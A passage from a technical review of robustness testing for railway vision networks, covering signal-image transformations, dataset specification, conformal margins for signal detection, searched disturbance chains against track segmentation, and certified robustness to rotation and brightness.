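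Splitting by sequence may not be enough. According to SystemX's *Validating the perception systems of the autonomous train*, the images come from two years of runs on the same line, so the same physical signal probably appears in several sequences. If a signal outside a station was red on most runs, a network could learn to predict "red" from the building behind the signal. A stricter split would keep all images of one physical signal together. FRSign's metadata include the date and time but no coordinates, so matching the signals would require another method.

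The repeated frames also limit what a perfect score could prove. If each FRSign sequence counts as one case, a system that made no errors on all 393 could still have a true error rate of 0.8%. Rotating every image by 31 angles would produce almost 3.3 million test cases, but they would show the same signals on the same line.

### Changes that turn one signal into another

Harb and colleagues list 18 states for the four panel types that control traffic. The table shows how changes to an image can turn one of these states into another.

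| Original signal | Change | What the image then shows |
|---|---|---|
| One red light: stop | Hue shift of 60° | One yellow light: warning |
| One yellow light: warning | Hue shift of 60° | One green light: go |
| One red light: stop | Brightness factor of 5 | One white light: manoeuvre |
| Two red lights: full stop | Dirt or a crop hides one lamp | One red light: stop |
| Two yellow lights, one above the other: speed limit 30 | Rotation by 90° | Two yellow lights side by side: slow down to 30 |
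| Flashing green light: slow down to 160 | Using a single frame | Steady green light: go |

A hue shift of 60° changes a red lamp with the pixel value (230, 40, 40) to yellow, (230, 230, 40). A test that keeps the old label "stop" counts the correct output "warning" as an error, and it passes a network that still outputs "stop", although that network may not be using colour. The lamp's position doesn't always determine the correct label, because position 1 on the three-lamp panel can hold a violet, red or yellow lamp.

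Strong brightening has a similar effect. With a factor of 5, a red lamp with RGB values (250, 60, 60) reaches the limit of 255 in all three channels and becomes white.

In French signalling, the horizontal pair of yellow lights tells the driver to slow down to 30 km/h, and the vertical pair means that the 30 km/h limit applies. *Yard to station automatic movement system analysis* (Thibault, Mostacchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a journey in which the train slows down after one signal announces the limit, then holds 30 km/h over a switch after another signal puts it into effect. Software that mistakes the vertical pair for the horizontal one could treat the limit as starting later and let the train take the switch too fast, unless it has stored the earlier announcement.

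Rotating the image by 90° also lays the whole panel on its side. A person might notice this and work out the original signal, so it is debatable whether the rotated image should be labelled "slow down" or has no correct label. Either way, the tester can't keep the old label and count disagreements as errors.

Cropping can also change which signal an image shows. On the five-lamp panel, red lights in lamps 2 and 5 mean a full stop, and lamp 2 alone means an ordinary stop. If the lamps are numbered in order along the panel, lamp 5 is at one end, and cropping it out turns a full stop into an ordinary stop. Fel's data augmentation included crops to as little as 80% of the image size, which could remove an end lamp if the image fits tightly around the panel.

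Fel also mirrored images from left to right. This doesn't change the number or colour of the lamps, and a horizontal pair stays horizontal, so the signal's state stays the same. Berghoff and colleagues similarly allowed flips of traffic signs if the label stayed the same. But a mirrored image can keep its label and still be unrealistic. One French panel is shaped like a reversed L, and its mirror image isn't among the six panel types in FRSign.

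A single image can't show whether a lamp is flashing, so a test of flashing signals has to transform a whole sequence of images and preserve its timing. Most of the panels in FRSign use LEDs that flicker at 100 Hz, too fast for people to notice, and Harb and colleagues found that too short a camera exposure can make a steady light appear to flash in the original recording. One cycle at 100 Hz takes 10 milliseconds, so the exposure has to last at least that long.

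### Deriving ranges for rotation, colour and brightness

A good test range has to keep the label correct and stay within what the train's camera could encounter. For rotation, the second limit is much stricter. A vertical pair of lamps stays closer to vertical than to horizontal until it is rotated by 45°, but a camera on a train never tilts that far.

The main cause of tilt is the track. On curves, railways raise the outer rail, which tilts the train and its camera while the signal post stays upright. If the rails are 1,500 mm apart and the outer one is 160 mm higher, the tilt is

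$$\theta = \arcsin\left(\frac{160}{1500}\right) \approx 6.1^\circ.$$

Allowing 1° each for the swaying of the train, an inaccurately mounted camera and a leaning post brings the total to about 9°. These allowances are guesses, and a real project would have to measure them, but a test range of about ±10° would be easy to defend. A failure at 30° would be weak evidence about the system's safety.

A camera with poor white balance multiplies the three colour channels by different factors. A hue shift doesn't reproduce this, so reducing its range isn't enough for colour changes. The table shows the effect of raising red by 10% and lowering blue by 10% on invented lamp colours.

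| Lamp | Before | After | Change in hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (230, 40, 40) | (253, 40, 36) | 0° to 1° |
| Yellow | (230, 180, 40) | (253, 180, 36) | 44° to 40° |
| White | (230, 230, 230) | (253, 230, 207) | No hue to 30°, a pale orange |

The white lamp changes the most and could start to look yellow. A hue shift changes red and yellow but not white. A tester should therefore vary the channel factors, within a range based on the camera's measured colour errors. The range should also be small enough that a lamp at the edge of its permitted colour doesn't look like a lamp of another colour.

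Brightness needs two factors instead of one, because lamps produce their own light. At dusk the panel and the trees get darker, but the lamp doesn't. With a mask $m$ that is 1 on the lit lamps and 0 elsewhere, a simple version is

$$x' = m \cdot x + (1-m) \cdot \beta x,$$

where $\beta$ is less than 1. This still leaves out the camera's longer exposure at night, which can turn the centre of a coloured lamp white.

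The farther away a signal is, the less blur a tester can add without changing what it shows. One of FRSign's cameras has pixels 3.45 micrometres wide. Assuming a 25 mm lens, each pixel would cover about 7 cm at 500 metres. Two lamps 30 cm apart would be about four pixels apart, and a blur of that width could merge two yellow lights into one. At 50 metres, the lamps would be about 43 pixels apart and the same blur would be harmless.

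### The 2020 proposal for specifying and checking a dataset

Picard and colleagues, mainly from Safran, Thales, SNCF and Continental, wanted to make decisions like these part of a formal process. They proposed three documents for the data behind a safety-critical system and used signal reading as their example.

The Dataset Definition Standard contains about 50 recommendations for any machine-learning system. One is to record the data with equipment as close as possible to what the finished system will use. Another is to include each class in the same proportion as in operation, unless there is a good reason not to. For example, a developer may want to include more red signals than a train normally encounters, for safety.

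The Dataset Requirement Specification applies these recommendations to one system. The signal reader has to work day and night, so the specification must include a range of light levels, though the paper gives no numbers. Engineers find other factors by tracing the light from its source to the camera sensor and asking what could change the image on the way. These factors include rain, camera vibration and the bank angle of the track, which tilts the signal in the image. Experienced drivers can add others, such as speed and sudden changes in contrast.

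The Dataset Verification Plan then gives a way to check each requirement. In the published example, a program uses the GPS position and time of each image to calculate how high the sun was. It counts the images in each category of sun elevation and compares the counts with the specification, allowing an error of at most 10% in each category. The team has to write this plan before recording, since nobody can check sun elevation later if the camera didn't save its position and the time.

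The 10% limit needs a clearer definition. If it means percentage points, a category that should contain 5% of the images could be empty and still pass. Counting images is also a weak check for video. The longest FRSign sequence has about 5,200 images, roughly 5% of the dataset, so one recording of a signal at dusk could fill a 5% category.

This process checks the data, not the trained network, and the paper doesn't include a transformation test, though one would fit naturally. The analysis of the light's path already identifies what can change, so the specification could also set the test ranges, such as ±10° of rotation. The verification plan could check that every altered image still has a correct label. Picard and colleagues require engineers to validate each pair of image and label before training, and an image still labelled "stop" after its red lamp has become yellow would fail.

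Altered images depart from the real camera process, so under the recommendation on recording equipment, the team would have to justify the difference and assess its effect. A darkened daytime image could then supplement night recordings, but shouldn't count as one.

### Conformal prediction for finding signals

*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) added a statistical guarantee to the detector that draws the box around a signal. Conformal prediction measures a model's errors on a separate set of labelled images and uses them to set a safety margin for new images.

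The team collected 1,395 images from videos of 25 French railway lines. They used 300 to choose a detector, 700 to calibrate the margins and 395 for the final test. In the calibration images, they measured how far each edge of the real signal extended beyond the predicted box. They then chose a margin for each edge that was large enough for about 97.5% of the detected signals. With $n$ signals and an allowed failure rate $\alpha$, the margin is the error in position

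$$k = \left\lceil (n+1)\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{4}\right)\right\rceil$$

when the errors are in order from smallest to largest. For 1,000 signals and $\alpha = 10\%$, this is the 976th. Each of the four edges can fail in at most 2.5% of cases, so the whole box fails in at most 10%.

Without margins, only 10.6% of the boxes around detected signals contained the whole signal. The figure is low partly because a box fails if it cuts off even a single row of pixels. Adding fixed margins in pixels raised the share to 92.1%. Margins proportional to box size raised it to 89.4%, slightly below the 90% target. This can happen because the guarantee is an average over many repetitions. The proportional margins made the area of the boxes 2.26 times as large, so more of the background reaches the classifier.

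The guarantee covers only signals that the detector finds. If it found 80% of them, about 72% of all signals would be completely inside a box. The team used another detector to pick out frames that seemed to contain a signal, which may hide some misses. Even when the box is correct, the classifier may still misread the lamps.

The guarantee also requires the calibration and test images to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their statistical pattern. Suppose the margin on one edge is 8 pixels because 97.5% of the calibration errors were no larger. If heavy rain doubles every error, that margin is enough only for signals whose error would have been 4 pixels or less in dry weather. If those make up 85% of signals, that edge alone fails in 15% of cases, which exceeds the 10% allowed for the whole box. The margin calculation doesn't reveal this failure because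 it uses only the calibration data, which hasn't changed.

A change in distance can break the guarantee in the same way. If the test signals are closer and appear twice as large, pixel errors may also double. Fixed margins would then be too small, but proportional margins would grow with the signal. A transformation test could measure these effects by altering only the test images and recalculating the share of complete boxes.

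Andéol and colleagues left at least three seconds between video images to make them less dependent on one another, but a train at 100 km/h covers only 83 metres in that time, so two images can still show the same signal. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantees will need to be adapted for continuous video.

Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, explains how the guarantee from standard conformal prediction differs from what a safety engineer would want. The standard guarantee is an average over all possible training sets and all future images. A stronger guarantee would apply to the particular training set the developer used. The ideal would apply to a particular image, such as one of a signal in fog, but that requires knowing how the system's inputs are distributed.

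### Planned tests and the closest published results

No published test seems to apply transformations like these to railway signal images and report how a classifier's accuracy changes. The closest recent plan is in a report by Thibault and colleagues for Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership. They built a simulated railway in a video-game engine to test software for driving trains from a depot to a station.

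The software first finds the track, then the signal panel and its lit lamps, and combines the results from several frames. It then looks up which states the signal can show and rejects any others. This check would catch a violet reading on a panel with no violet lamp, but not a red light misread as yellow on a panel that can show both.

The plan is to repeat three journeys under different conditions:

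- the sun at sunrise, noon and dusk, with three levels of cloud
- fog, light rain, heavy rain and snow
- glare from the sun, the lights of passing trains and platform screens
- different camera positions and lens properties

The passing trains are a useful addition because their red tail lights could be mistaken for a signal. Simulation also avoids some labelling problems, since the software records which lamps are on and can darken the scene without dimming them. The weather effects, however, are filters applied to the finished image, so they may share some weaknesses of other artificial changes. Thibault and colleagues leave the results to a later report. They mention that their panel detector performs poorly in rain but give no figures.

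VALU3S, another research project, planned to use real journeys. Its *Railway signal detector* describes repeated trips along the same route in low light and bad weather, and its *Computer vision system's operating limitations identification* proposes comparing the results to find the conditions in which the system is no longer safe. Both are plans and report no results. Real trips would include camera effects that software changes to images do not reproduce, but each trip needs new labels because the same signal may show a different colour.

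*Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (Otte, Yang and Oswan, 2024) used rain, fog, blur and noise to test a network that finds railway tracks, not signal lights. The nearest results for lamps are from factories. *Detection and Classification of Industrial Signal Lights for Factory Floors* (2020) tested a network that reads the coloured lights on machines. On the largest images (20 × 45 pixels), accuracy fell to about 84% with moderate defocus blur and 52% with severe blur. Accuracy was lower on smaller images, and moderate changes in lighting reduced it less than blur did.

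Factory lights are too different from railway signals for these percentages to apply to both. But with the camera and lens assumed earlier, a signal panel 2.5 metres tall would be only about 36 pixels high at 500 metres, which is smaller than the largest factory images. A test of railway signals should therefore combine blur with distance, because a network that recognises a blurred signal nearby may fail to recognise the same signal further away.

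## Searching for disturbances that defeat railway track detection

A camera on a train can meet rain, blur and sensor noise in the same picture, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. Suppose a tester has eight disturbances at five strengths each and applies up to three of them, one after another. The order matters, because blurring a noisy image smooths the noise, while adding noise to a blurred image leaves both. The number of different treatments is

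$$8\cdot 5 + (8\cdot 7)\cdot 5^2 + (8\cdot 7\cdot 6)\cdot 5^3 = 40 + 1{,}400 + 42{,}000 = 43{,}440.$$

At 20 images per second, applying them all to 300 images would take seven and a half days.

In their 2024 study at Siemens, Otte and colleagues used 12 disturbances in chains of six, which can be chosen and ordered in 665,280 ways. If each disturbance had only one setting with five possible values, there would be 10.4 billion chains, and testing them all on 300 images would take about 4,900 years. The researchers therefore used an optimisation program to search for damaging chains, with a limit of 5,000 attempts per group of images. The search took about 20 hours for a group of 300.

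### Scoring a mask instead of a label

The network they tested is a U-net, a common design for segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of an image. Its output is a mask that marks the pixels belonging to railway tracks. A mask is rarely entirely right or wrong, so testers measure how well it overlaps with a reference mask. If $P$ is the set of pixels the network marks and $M$ the set in the reference, the intersection over union (IoU) is

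$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap M|}{|P \cup M|}.$$

If both masks contain 10,000 pixels and share 8,000, the IoU is 8,000/12,000, or 0.67.

Unlike the label of a traffic sign, the correct mask rotates with the picture, so the metamorphic relation becomes

$$f(t(x)) = t(f(x)).$$

Rotating the image without rotating the reference mask creates false failures. A rotation of 2° moves a point 500 pixels below the centre about 17 pixels sideways. If the track is 100 pixels wide there, even a perfect network would have an IoU of only 83/117, or 0.71, with the unrotated mask at that height. If zooming pushes the whole track out of the frame, the reference mask is empty, and one wrongly marked pixel gives an IoU of 0.

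Changes to brightness, noise or blur don't move the track, so the mask stays the same. *ROSE-SAM3* (2026), a study of aerial and satellite images, uses only changes of this kind. Otte and colleagues also included geometric changes and altered the mask to match. The search maximised the average loss of overlap over $N$ images,

$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\text{IoU}(\hat y_i, y_i) - \text{IoU}(\hat y_i', y_i')\Big],$$

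where $\hat y$ is the network's mask, $y$ is the reference, and a prime marks the disturbed version. (The formula printed in the paper uses the original reference in both terms, which is probably shorthand.)

This loss also includes drops in the network's confidence. The U-net gives every pixel a probability of being track, and the researchers averaged the IoU over three cut-offs, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, in case the probabilities were poorly calibrated. If a disturbance lowers the probability of every correctly marked pixel from 0.995 to 0.95, the mask at the 0.5 cut-off doesn't change, but the IoU at 0.99 falls to zero and the average can fall by 0.33. A loss of 0.33 therefore may not mean that a third of the track has disappeared from the mask.

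Other studies use a ratio instead of a difference. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) divides the mean IoU over all disturbed images by the IoU on the originals. Falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and from 0.50 to 0.20 are both differences of 0.30, but the ratios are 67% and 40%. Both measures are averages, so neither shows how many images fail badly.

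### Grouping the images and searching for a chain

The images came from RailSem19, a public collection of 8,500 photographs taken from trains and trams. Lowering the contrast does more harm at night than at noon, and a single chain for all the images would hide such differences. The team therefore divided the photographs into 30 clusters of similar images. A pretrained network described each image with about 1,700 numbers, a second program reduced these to 10, and k-means, a standard clustering method, assigned each image to the nearest cluster centre.

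The team then ran a separate search on each cluster, using a method called differential evolution. It keeps a population of candidate chains, each written as a list of numbers $\theta$ that encodes the six disturbances, their order and their settings. In its basic form, the method builds a new candidate from three existing ones:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_a + F(\theta_b - \theta_c).$$

For example, if the three have blur strengths of 2, 5 and 3 and $F$ is 0.8, the new strength is $2 + 0.8 \times (5 - 3) = 3.6$. The program mixes the new list with an existing one, applies the resulting chain to every image in the cluster, and keeps either that chain or the existing one, whichever causes the greater loss.

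This search uses only the network's output, so a railway could test a supplier's network without seeing its internal numbers. It doesn't need gradients, which are generally unavailable for effects such as simulated rain. But the same settings have to produce nearly the same picture each time, or one chain may seem better than another only by chance. The team's zoom function originally cropped at random, so they added the crop's coordinates to the settings. Rain alone had six settings: opaqueness, size, density, blur, angle and speed.

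### Failures at night, behind wipers and in cities

The table shows the loss for ten of the 30 clusters. An asterisk means that the team switched off brightness changes for that cluster because these changes made the network too easy to defeat.

| Images in the cluster | Number | Mean loss of IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Night and tunnels* | 309 | 0.65 |
| Brown soil, with wiper* | 92 | 0.46 |
| Snow, with wiper | 97 | 0.44 |
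| City streets | 631 | 0.42 |
| Cloudy evenings* | 195 | 0.34 |
| Snow | 419 | 0.22 |
| Suburbs | 313 | 0.14 |
| Rails on gravel | 431 | 0.10 |
| Rails on gravel, with trees | 444 | 0.08 |
| Grass, with wiper | 104 | 0.08 |

Half the clusters lost 0.16 or less. Otte and colleagues conclude that the network is less robust on dark images, images with windscreen wipers and complex urban scenes. The evidence is strongest for darkness, because the night cluster had the greatest loss even without brightness changes. The evidence for wipers is less consistent, as losses in the six wiper clusters ranged from 0.08 to 0.46.

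The paper gives one complete chain, for snowy scenes with a wiper. That chain applies blur, noise, an affine distortion (such as a shift, rotation or shear), zoom, rain and padding, in that order. Blur appeared in the chains for all 30 clusters, always near the start. Snow tended to come late, probably because later disturbances would have weakened it. Fog appeared in only three chains.

Before the search, the team limited the strength of each disturbance so that all of them did about the same average damage. How often a disturbance appears therefore depends on how well it combines with others. Fog appears rarely, but that doesn't mean the network copes well with it, and real fog may be much thicker than the limit allowed.

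The network was also trained on RailSem19, and the clusters seem to cover nearly the whole collection, so many of the test images were probably in its training data. On new photographs, the IoU might be lower before any disturbance, and the disturbances could reduce it by more or less.

Some reference masks are wrong as well. In *RailSafeNet*, Valach and Gruber (2025) inspected RailSem19 by hand and found many misleading labels and missing objects. They kept 11 classes, including the track classes, and dropped those with poor masks. A faulty reference affects the IoU both before and after a disturbance, so some of the error cancels out of the drop in IoU.

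Otte and colleagues suggest adding disturbed images from the weakest clusters to the training data. Valach and Gruber trained their networks with simulated rain, fog, snow, sun glare and noise, and reached an IoU of 0.65, up from 0.58 in early runs without augmentation. They also changed the training settings and cleaned up the output masks, so it is unclear how much the simulated weather helped. They report no test on disturbed images, so it is also unclear whether it made the networks more robust.

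### Comparison with grid and pairwise testing

Pairwise testing is a common way to shrink a grid to a small set of tests in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once. With eight disturbances that can each be off or at one of five strengths, a full grid has $6^8$, or about 1.7 million, combinations, even ignoring order. Pairwise testing needs at most 49 tests. But those 49 tests include at most 2,744 of the 12,096 possible combinations of three settings, so they would miss most failures that occur only when three particular settings are combined. BSI's tests on traffic signs had already found failures that occurred only when two changes were combined.

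Otte and colleagues argue that their search goes beyond both methods because it uses each result to choose the next attempt. This is plausible, but they report no grid, pairwise or random test with the same budget of 5,000 attempts, so it is unclear how much of the damage a random search would have found. Their search also covers a tiny part of the possible chains, so its results are lower bounds on the worst loss.

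In *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß list the method among four robustness metrics from safe.trAIn, a German research project on the safety argument for driverless regional trains.

### Would a train ever meet these images?

Otte and colleagues set limits on the disturbances before searching, because an optimiser that can change anything will find images that no train will ever meet. Reducing the contrast to zero, for example, defeats every network, but the result is uninformative. They increased each setting until the mean IoU over the whole dataset had fallen by about 1%, and used the setting's value at that point as its maximum.

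These limits rule out the most trivial failures, but they are looser than they sound. A disturbance that harms only a few images can be severe on those images and still have a small average effect. If 1% means 0.01 of IoU, a disturbance could cost the 309 night images

$$\frac{0.01 \times 8{,}500}{309} \approx 0.28$$

each and have no effect on the rest. The team's decision to switch off brightness changes in five clusters suggests that this happened. Part of the loss at night may therefore come from a single disturbance, not from a combination. For city streets, the same calculation gives at most 0.13 per setting, so the loss of 0.42 must come from several settings together, unless some disturbances improved the results on other images. A limit for each cluster would be a better safeguard, as would reporting the loss from each disturbance alone.

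The limits also apply to each setting separately, so six mild disturbances can still combine into an unrealistic picture. The order of disturbances can be unrealistic too. Light passes through the rain, then the lens, then reaches the sensor, so sensor noise can't come before rain. The published chain adds rain after blur and noise, so neither affects the raindrops. Using one fixed physical order would reduce the 665,280 ordered selections to 924, and the search could use its attempts to explore settings instead.

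The objection is much weaker with stricter limits, but it still applies in part, because a search can show that a damaging combination exists within the limits, but not how often trains would meet it. Engineers could ask people to mark the track in the worst images. If people can do this easily, the network has a weakness worth fixing. Engineers could also look for real recordings with similar blur, rain and light, to see whether the network fails on those too.

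### Obstacle detection in artificial rain and smog

A test site can produce bad weather in front of a real camera. Guo and Rambach (2025), in *SynRailObs*, trained networks to detect obstacles on railways, which is a different task from marking the track. The training images showed people, rocks, vehicles and other objects pasted onto 10,000 backgrounds from train videos. The test images came from an 80-metre site in Chengdu with a rain and smog simulator.

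The table gives the mean average precision out of 100, a score that falls with missed obstacles and false alarms. (The paper prints the foggy score for RE-DETR as 0.468.)

| Conditions | RE-DETR | Faster R-CNN | NanoDet | YOLOv5-s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 63.7 | 59.1 | 59.2 | 58.7 |
| Rain | 53.9 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 52.4 |
| Fog | 46.8 | 40.9 | 36.1 | 38.9 |
| Darkness | 34.1 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

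On average, the networks lost about 8 points in rain, 20 in fog and 29 in the dark. Guo and Rambach call the results in fog and darkness unacceptable for safety-critical use. They suspect that the networks had too few training images of these conditions. Their description of the backgrounds supports this, since it lists sunny, rainy and snowy weather but neither fog nor night. But fog and darkness also remove information from the picture, so the networks might have done badly even with more training data. Retraining with foggy and dark backgrounds would show how much each explanation contributes, but the study didn't do this.

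Both studies had their worst results in the dark, although they used different tasks and measures. They are harder to compare on fog. The fog in *ROSE-SAM3* is an even layer of light grey over the whole picture, while real fog hides distant objects much more than near ones. In uniform fog, the contrast at distance $d$ is roughly

$$C(d) = C_0\, e^{-\beta d}.$$

If visibility is 200 metres, meaning that 5% of the contrast remains at that distance, an object at 50 metres keeps 47% of its contrast and one at 500 metres keeps less than 0.1%. An even grey layer instead lowers the contrast of near and distant track by the same proportion. An 80-metre site has real smog, but nothing there is far enough away to test whether a train could stop in time. Distance was already a problem at the site, where obstacles 70 metres away were less than 20 pixels in size.

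The event results look better. For each 15-second video, the software took a majority vote over 10 frames per second, and the networks were right in 92.7% to 97.2% of cases. But Guo and Rambach don't break these figures down by weather, so it's unclear whether voting also helps in fog or darkness.

### RAIL-BENCH

Until recently, researchers had no shared test for comparing such networks. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) provides one with five tasks: detecting tracks, detecting objects, marking vegetation, following people through a video, and estimating the camera's movement. For tracks and objects, it has 1,500 training, 500 validation and 500 test images. The three sets come from different places, so a network can't score well by memorising a location. The test labels are secret, and teams upload their predictions for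 automatic scoring.

The benchmark represents each rail as a line instead of a mask. Its new measure, LineAP, cuts the predicted and reference lines into short segments. A predicted segment matches a reference segment if the two are close enough and their directions differ by less than 10°. The permitted distance is a fraction of the track's width at that height in the image. A limit of 10% corresponds to about 16 cm on the ground, or 10 pixels where the track is 100 pixels wide. Farther away, the limit shrinks to a minimum of 5 pixels. With a fixed limit in pixels, the same error on the ground would count as worse near the train than far away.

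A second measure, ChamferAP, scores complete lines, which matter for working out which track the train is on. The two measures can rank networks differently. YOLinO, which predicts short segments, scored higher than CLRNet, trained only on the new images, on LineAP (59.2 against 55.8) but lower on ChamferAP (21.5 against 35.4).

RAIL-BENCH contains real photographs taken in varied weather, but Bätz and colleagues describe no artificially disturbed images and give no separate scores for rain, fog or darkness. Testers could add disturbances to the 500 validation images, whose labels are public. After rotating an image, they would only need to rotate the points of each reference line to match. LineAP would show how many more rail segments the network misplaces by over 16 cm after a disturbance, which is easier to relate to a real track than a loss of IoU.

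## Mathematical guarantees against rotation and brightness changes

A search like Otte and colleagues' can find a damaging setting, but it can also miss one that it never tried. Certified robustness avoids this problem by giving a mathematical guarantee that the answer for one picture stays the same at every angle in a given range.

Researchers usually report the certified accuracy, which is the share of all test pictures that a model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Some proofs hold with certainty, while others hold with a stated probability and have so far worked better on large networks.

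### A vote over random brightness changes

The main probabilistic method is randomized smoothing, which runs the network on many randomly altered copies of the picture and returns the most frequent answer. Researchers first used it against small changes to individual pixel values. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) extended it to changes defined by a parameter, such as a rotation angle.

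Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a brightness change adds the same number $b$ to all of them. The procedure for one picture is then:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$, here 0.4.
2. Draw $b$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, add it to every pixel, and record the network's answer.
3. Repeat this many times and return the label with the most votes.
4. Calculate the guaranteed radius from the vote shares.

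If the winning label's share is at least $p_A$ and every other label's share is at most $p_B$, the radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes 1.28). If "stop" gets 90% of the votes and no other label gets more than 10%, the radius is $0.2 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.51$. The vote would still come out as "stop" if the whole picture were up to 0.51 brighter or darker, which is about 130 of the usual 255 levels.

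The formula is based on the worst-case arrangement of wrong votes across the random settings. In the example, the network would fail at every setting above 0.51, and 10% of draws from a normal distribution with this $\sigma$ are above that value. Brightening the picture by 0.3 before the vote moves the centre of the random settings from 0 to 0.3 and raises the share of wrong votes to about 30%. Brightening it by 0.51 puts half of the draws above 0.51, and "stop" loses its majority. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other arrangement of the wrong votes would change the majority at a smaller brightness shift.

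The true vote share is unknown, so the software has to estimate it cautiously. With 90 correct votes out of 100, the true share is at least about 77% (at 99.9% confidence), and the radius is only 0.30. With 90,000 out of 100,000, the lower bound rises to 89.7% and the radius to 0.51. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a car would have to run the network many times on every sign, which is also a practical problem.

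The calculation also requires that two brightness changes in a row have the same effect as their sum applied once. This holds only if pixel values aren't clipped at the minimum and maximum. On the 0 to 255 scale, brightening a pixel from 200 by 100 levels gives 255 after clipping, and darkening it by 100 levels then gives 155 instead of 200. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, therefore left clipping out. As a result, their guarantee covers pictures with pixel values above the maximum, which no camera produces, but not real overexposed pictures.

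Within that limit, the brightness results were very good. On ImageNet, their voting classifier had a clean accuracy of 72.2% and a certified accuracy of 70.0% for brightness changes of up to 0.4 in either direction. An ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 74.4%, but this fell to 18.4% when the researchers searched the same range for a harmful setting. For multiplication by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4, which is closer to the brightness formula in most transformation tests, the classifier's certified accuracy was 63.6%.

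### Why two rotations of 15° do not equal one of 30°

Rotating a picture requires interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels. For example, shifting the pixel row (0, 0, 200, 0, 0) to the right by half a pixel gives (0, 0, 100, 100, 0), and shifting it by another half gives (0, 0, 50, 100, 50), whereas a single shift by a whole pixel gives (0, 0, 0, 200, 0). For the same reason, rotating a picture twice by 15° blurs it more than rotating it once by 30°, and rotating it back doesn't restore the original. A vote over random angles may still make a network more robust in practice, but the radius formula no longer proves that it is robust.

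Li and colleagues solved this by adding the random noise to the pixels instead of the angle. They rotate the picture to many closely spaced angles $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N$ and take a vote over noisy copies at each one. Each vote gives a radius, now measured as a distance between pictures, and $R$ is the smallest of these radii. The rotated picture at an untested angle differs a little from its nearest tested neighbour. If even the largest such difference is smaller than $R$, the votes cover every angle in the range $S$:

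$$\max_{\alpha \in S}\ \min_{i}\ \lVert \phi(x,\alpha) - \phi(x,\alpha_i)\rVert_2 < R,$$

where $\phi(x,\alpha)$ is the picture $x$ rotated by $\alpha$.

The left side again involves infinitely many angles, so the software needs a limit on how fast the picture can change as it turns. It calculates this limit, called a Lipschitz constant, from the contrast between neighbouring pixels and their distance from the centre. It then measures the difference between pictures at finer steps between the tested angles and adds the most it could increase between those steps. In one CIFAR-10 setting, the researchers used 556 angles with 200 finer steps for each interval. The finer steps take little computation because the software only compares pictures and doesn't run the network.

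The tested angles have to be very close together. With the noise level used for ImageNet, 0.5, and a vote share of 90% at the weakest angle, $R$ is 0.64. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so two neighbouring pictures may differ by a typical (root-mean-square) amount of only

$$\frac{0.64}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \times 255 \approx 0.4$$

brightness levels per value. Certifying one ImageNet picture took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds.

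### Rotation results and the loss of clean accuracy

The table compares certified accuracy with the accuracy that remained after a search for harmful angles. All figures are for 500 test pictures per dataset.

| Dataset | Rotation range | Ordinary network, unaltered | Ordinary network, after search | TSS, after search | TSS, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±50° | 98.6% | 11.0% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
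| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 88.6% | 65.4% | 76.4% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 88.6% | 21.4% | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet | ±30° | 74.4% | 37.0% | 37.8% | 30.4% |

On MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at ±30°, the guaranteed accuracy is far above the ordinary network's accuracy when the researchers searched for harmful angles. On ImageNet, the guarantee came with a large drop in accuracy on unaltered pictures. The TSS classifier got 46.2% of them right, 28 points fewer than the ordinary network, and it did no better than that network under the search.

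Li and colleagues explain this by saying that a single rotation is "too weak to attack even an undefended model". This overstates their own results, because the search halved the ordinary network's accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues found a similar drop on ImageNet when they tested 31 angles. It is more accurate to say that rotation harms an ordinary ImageNet network about as much as the noise and rotation together harm the smoothed one.

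The noise is probably the main cause of the lost accuracy. A standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 is 127 brightness levels, so the network receives an image that is mostly noise. Adding less noise preserves more accuracy but gives a weaker guarantee.

| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, ±30° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.50 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 1.00 | 32.2% | 20.0% |

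With rotation of up to 30° and brightness changes of up to 0.2 together, certified accuracy was 61.4% on CIFAR-10 and 26.8% on ImageNet, only a few points lower than for rotation alone. A proof for two changes at once is especially useful because finite tests cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations.

The TSS rotation also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture. This avoids having to fill the empty corners, but it removes 21% of a square picture. A round traffic sign would stay intact, but a triangular one that fills the frame would lose its lower corners.

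### Bounding every pixel for certain

The alternative is to prove the result without random sampling. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster version of an earlier method, DeepG. The researchers, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing, but their published results are for standard image collections.

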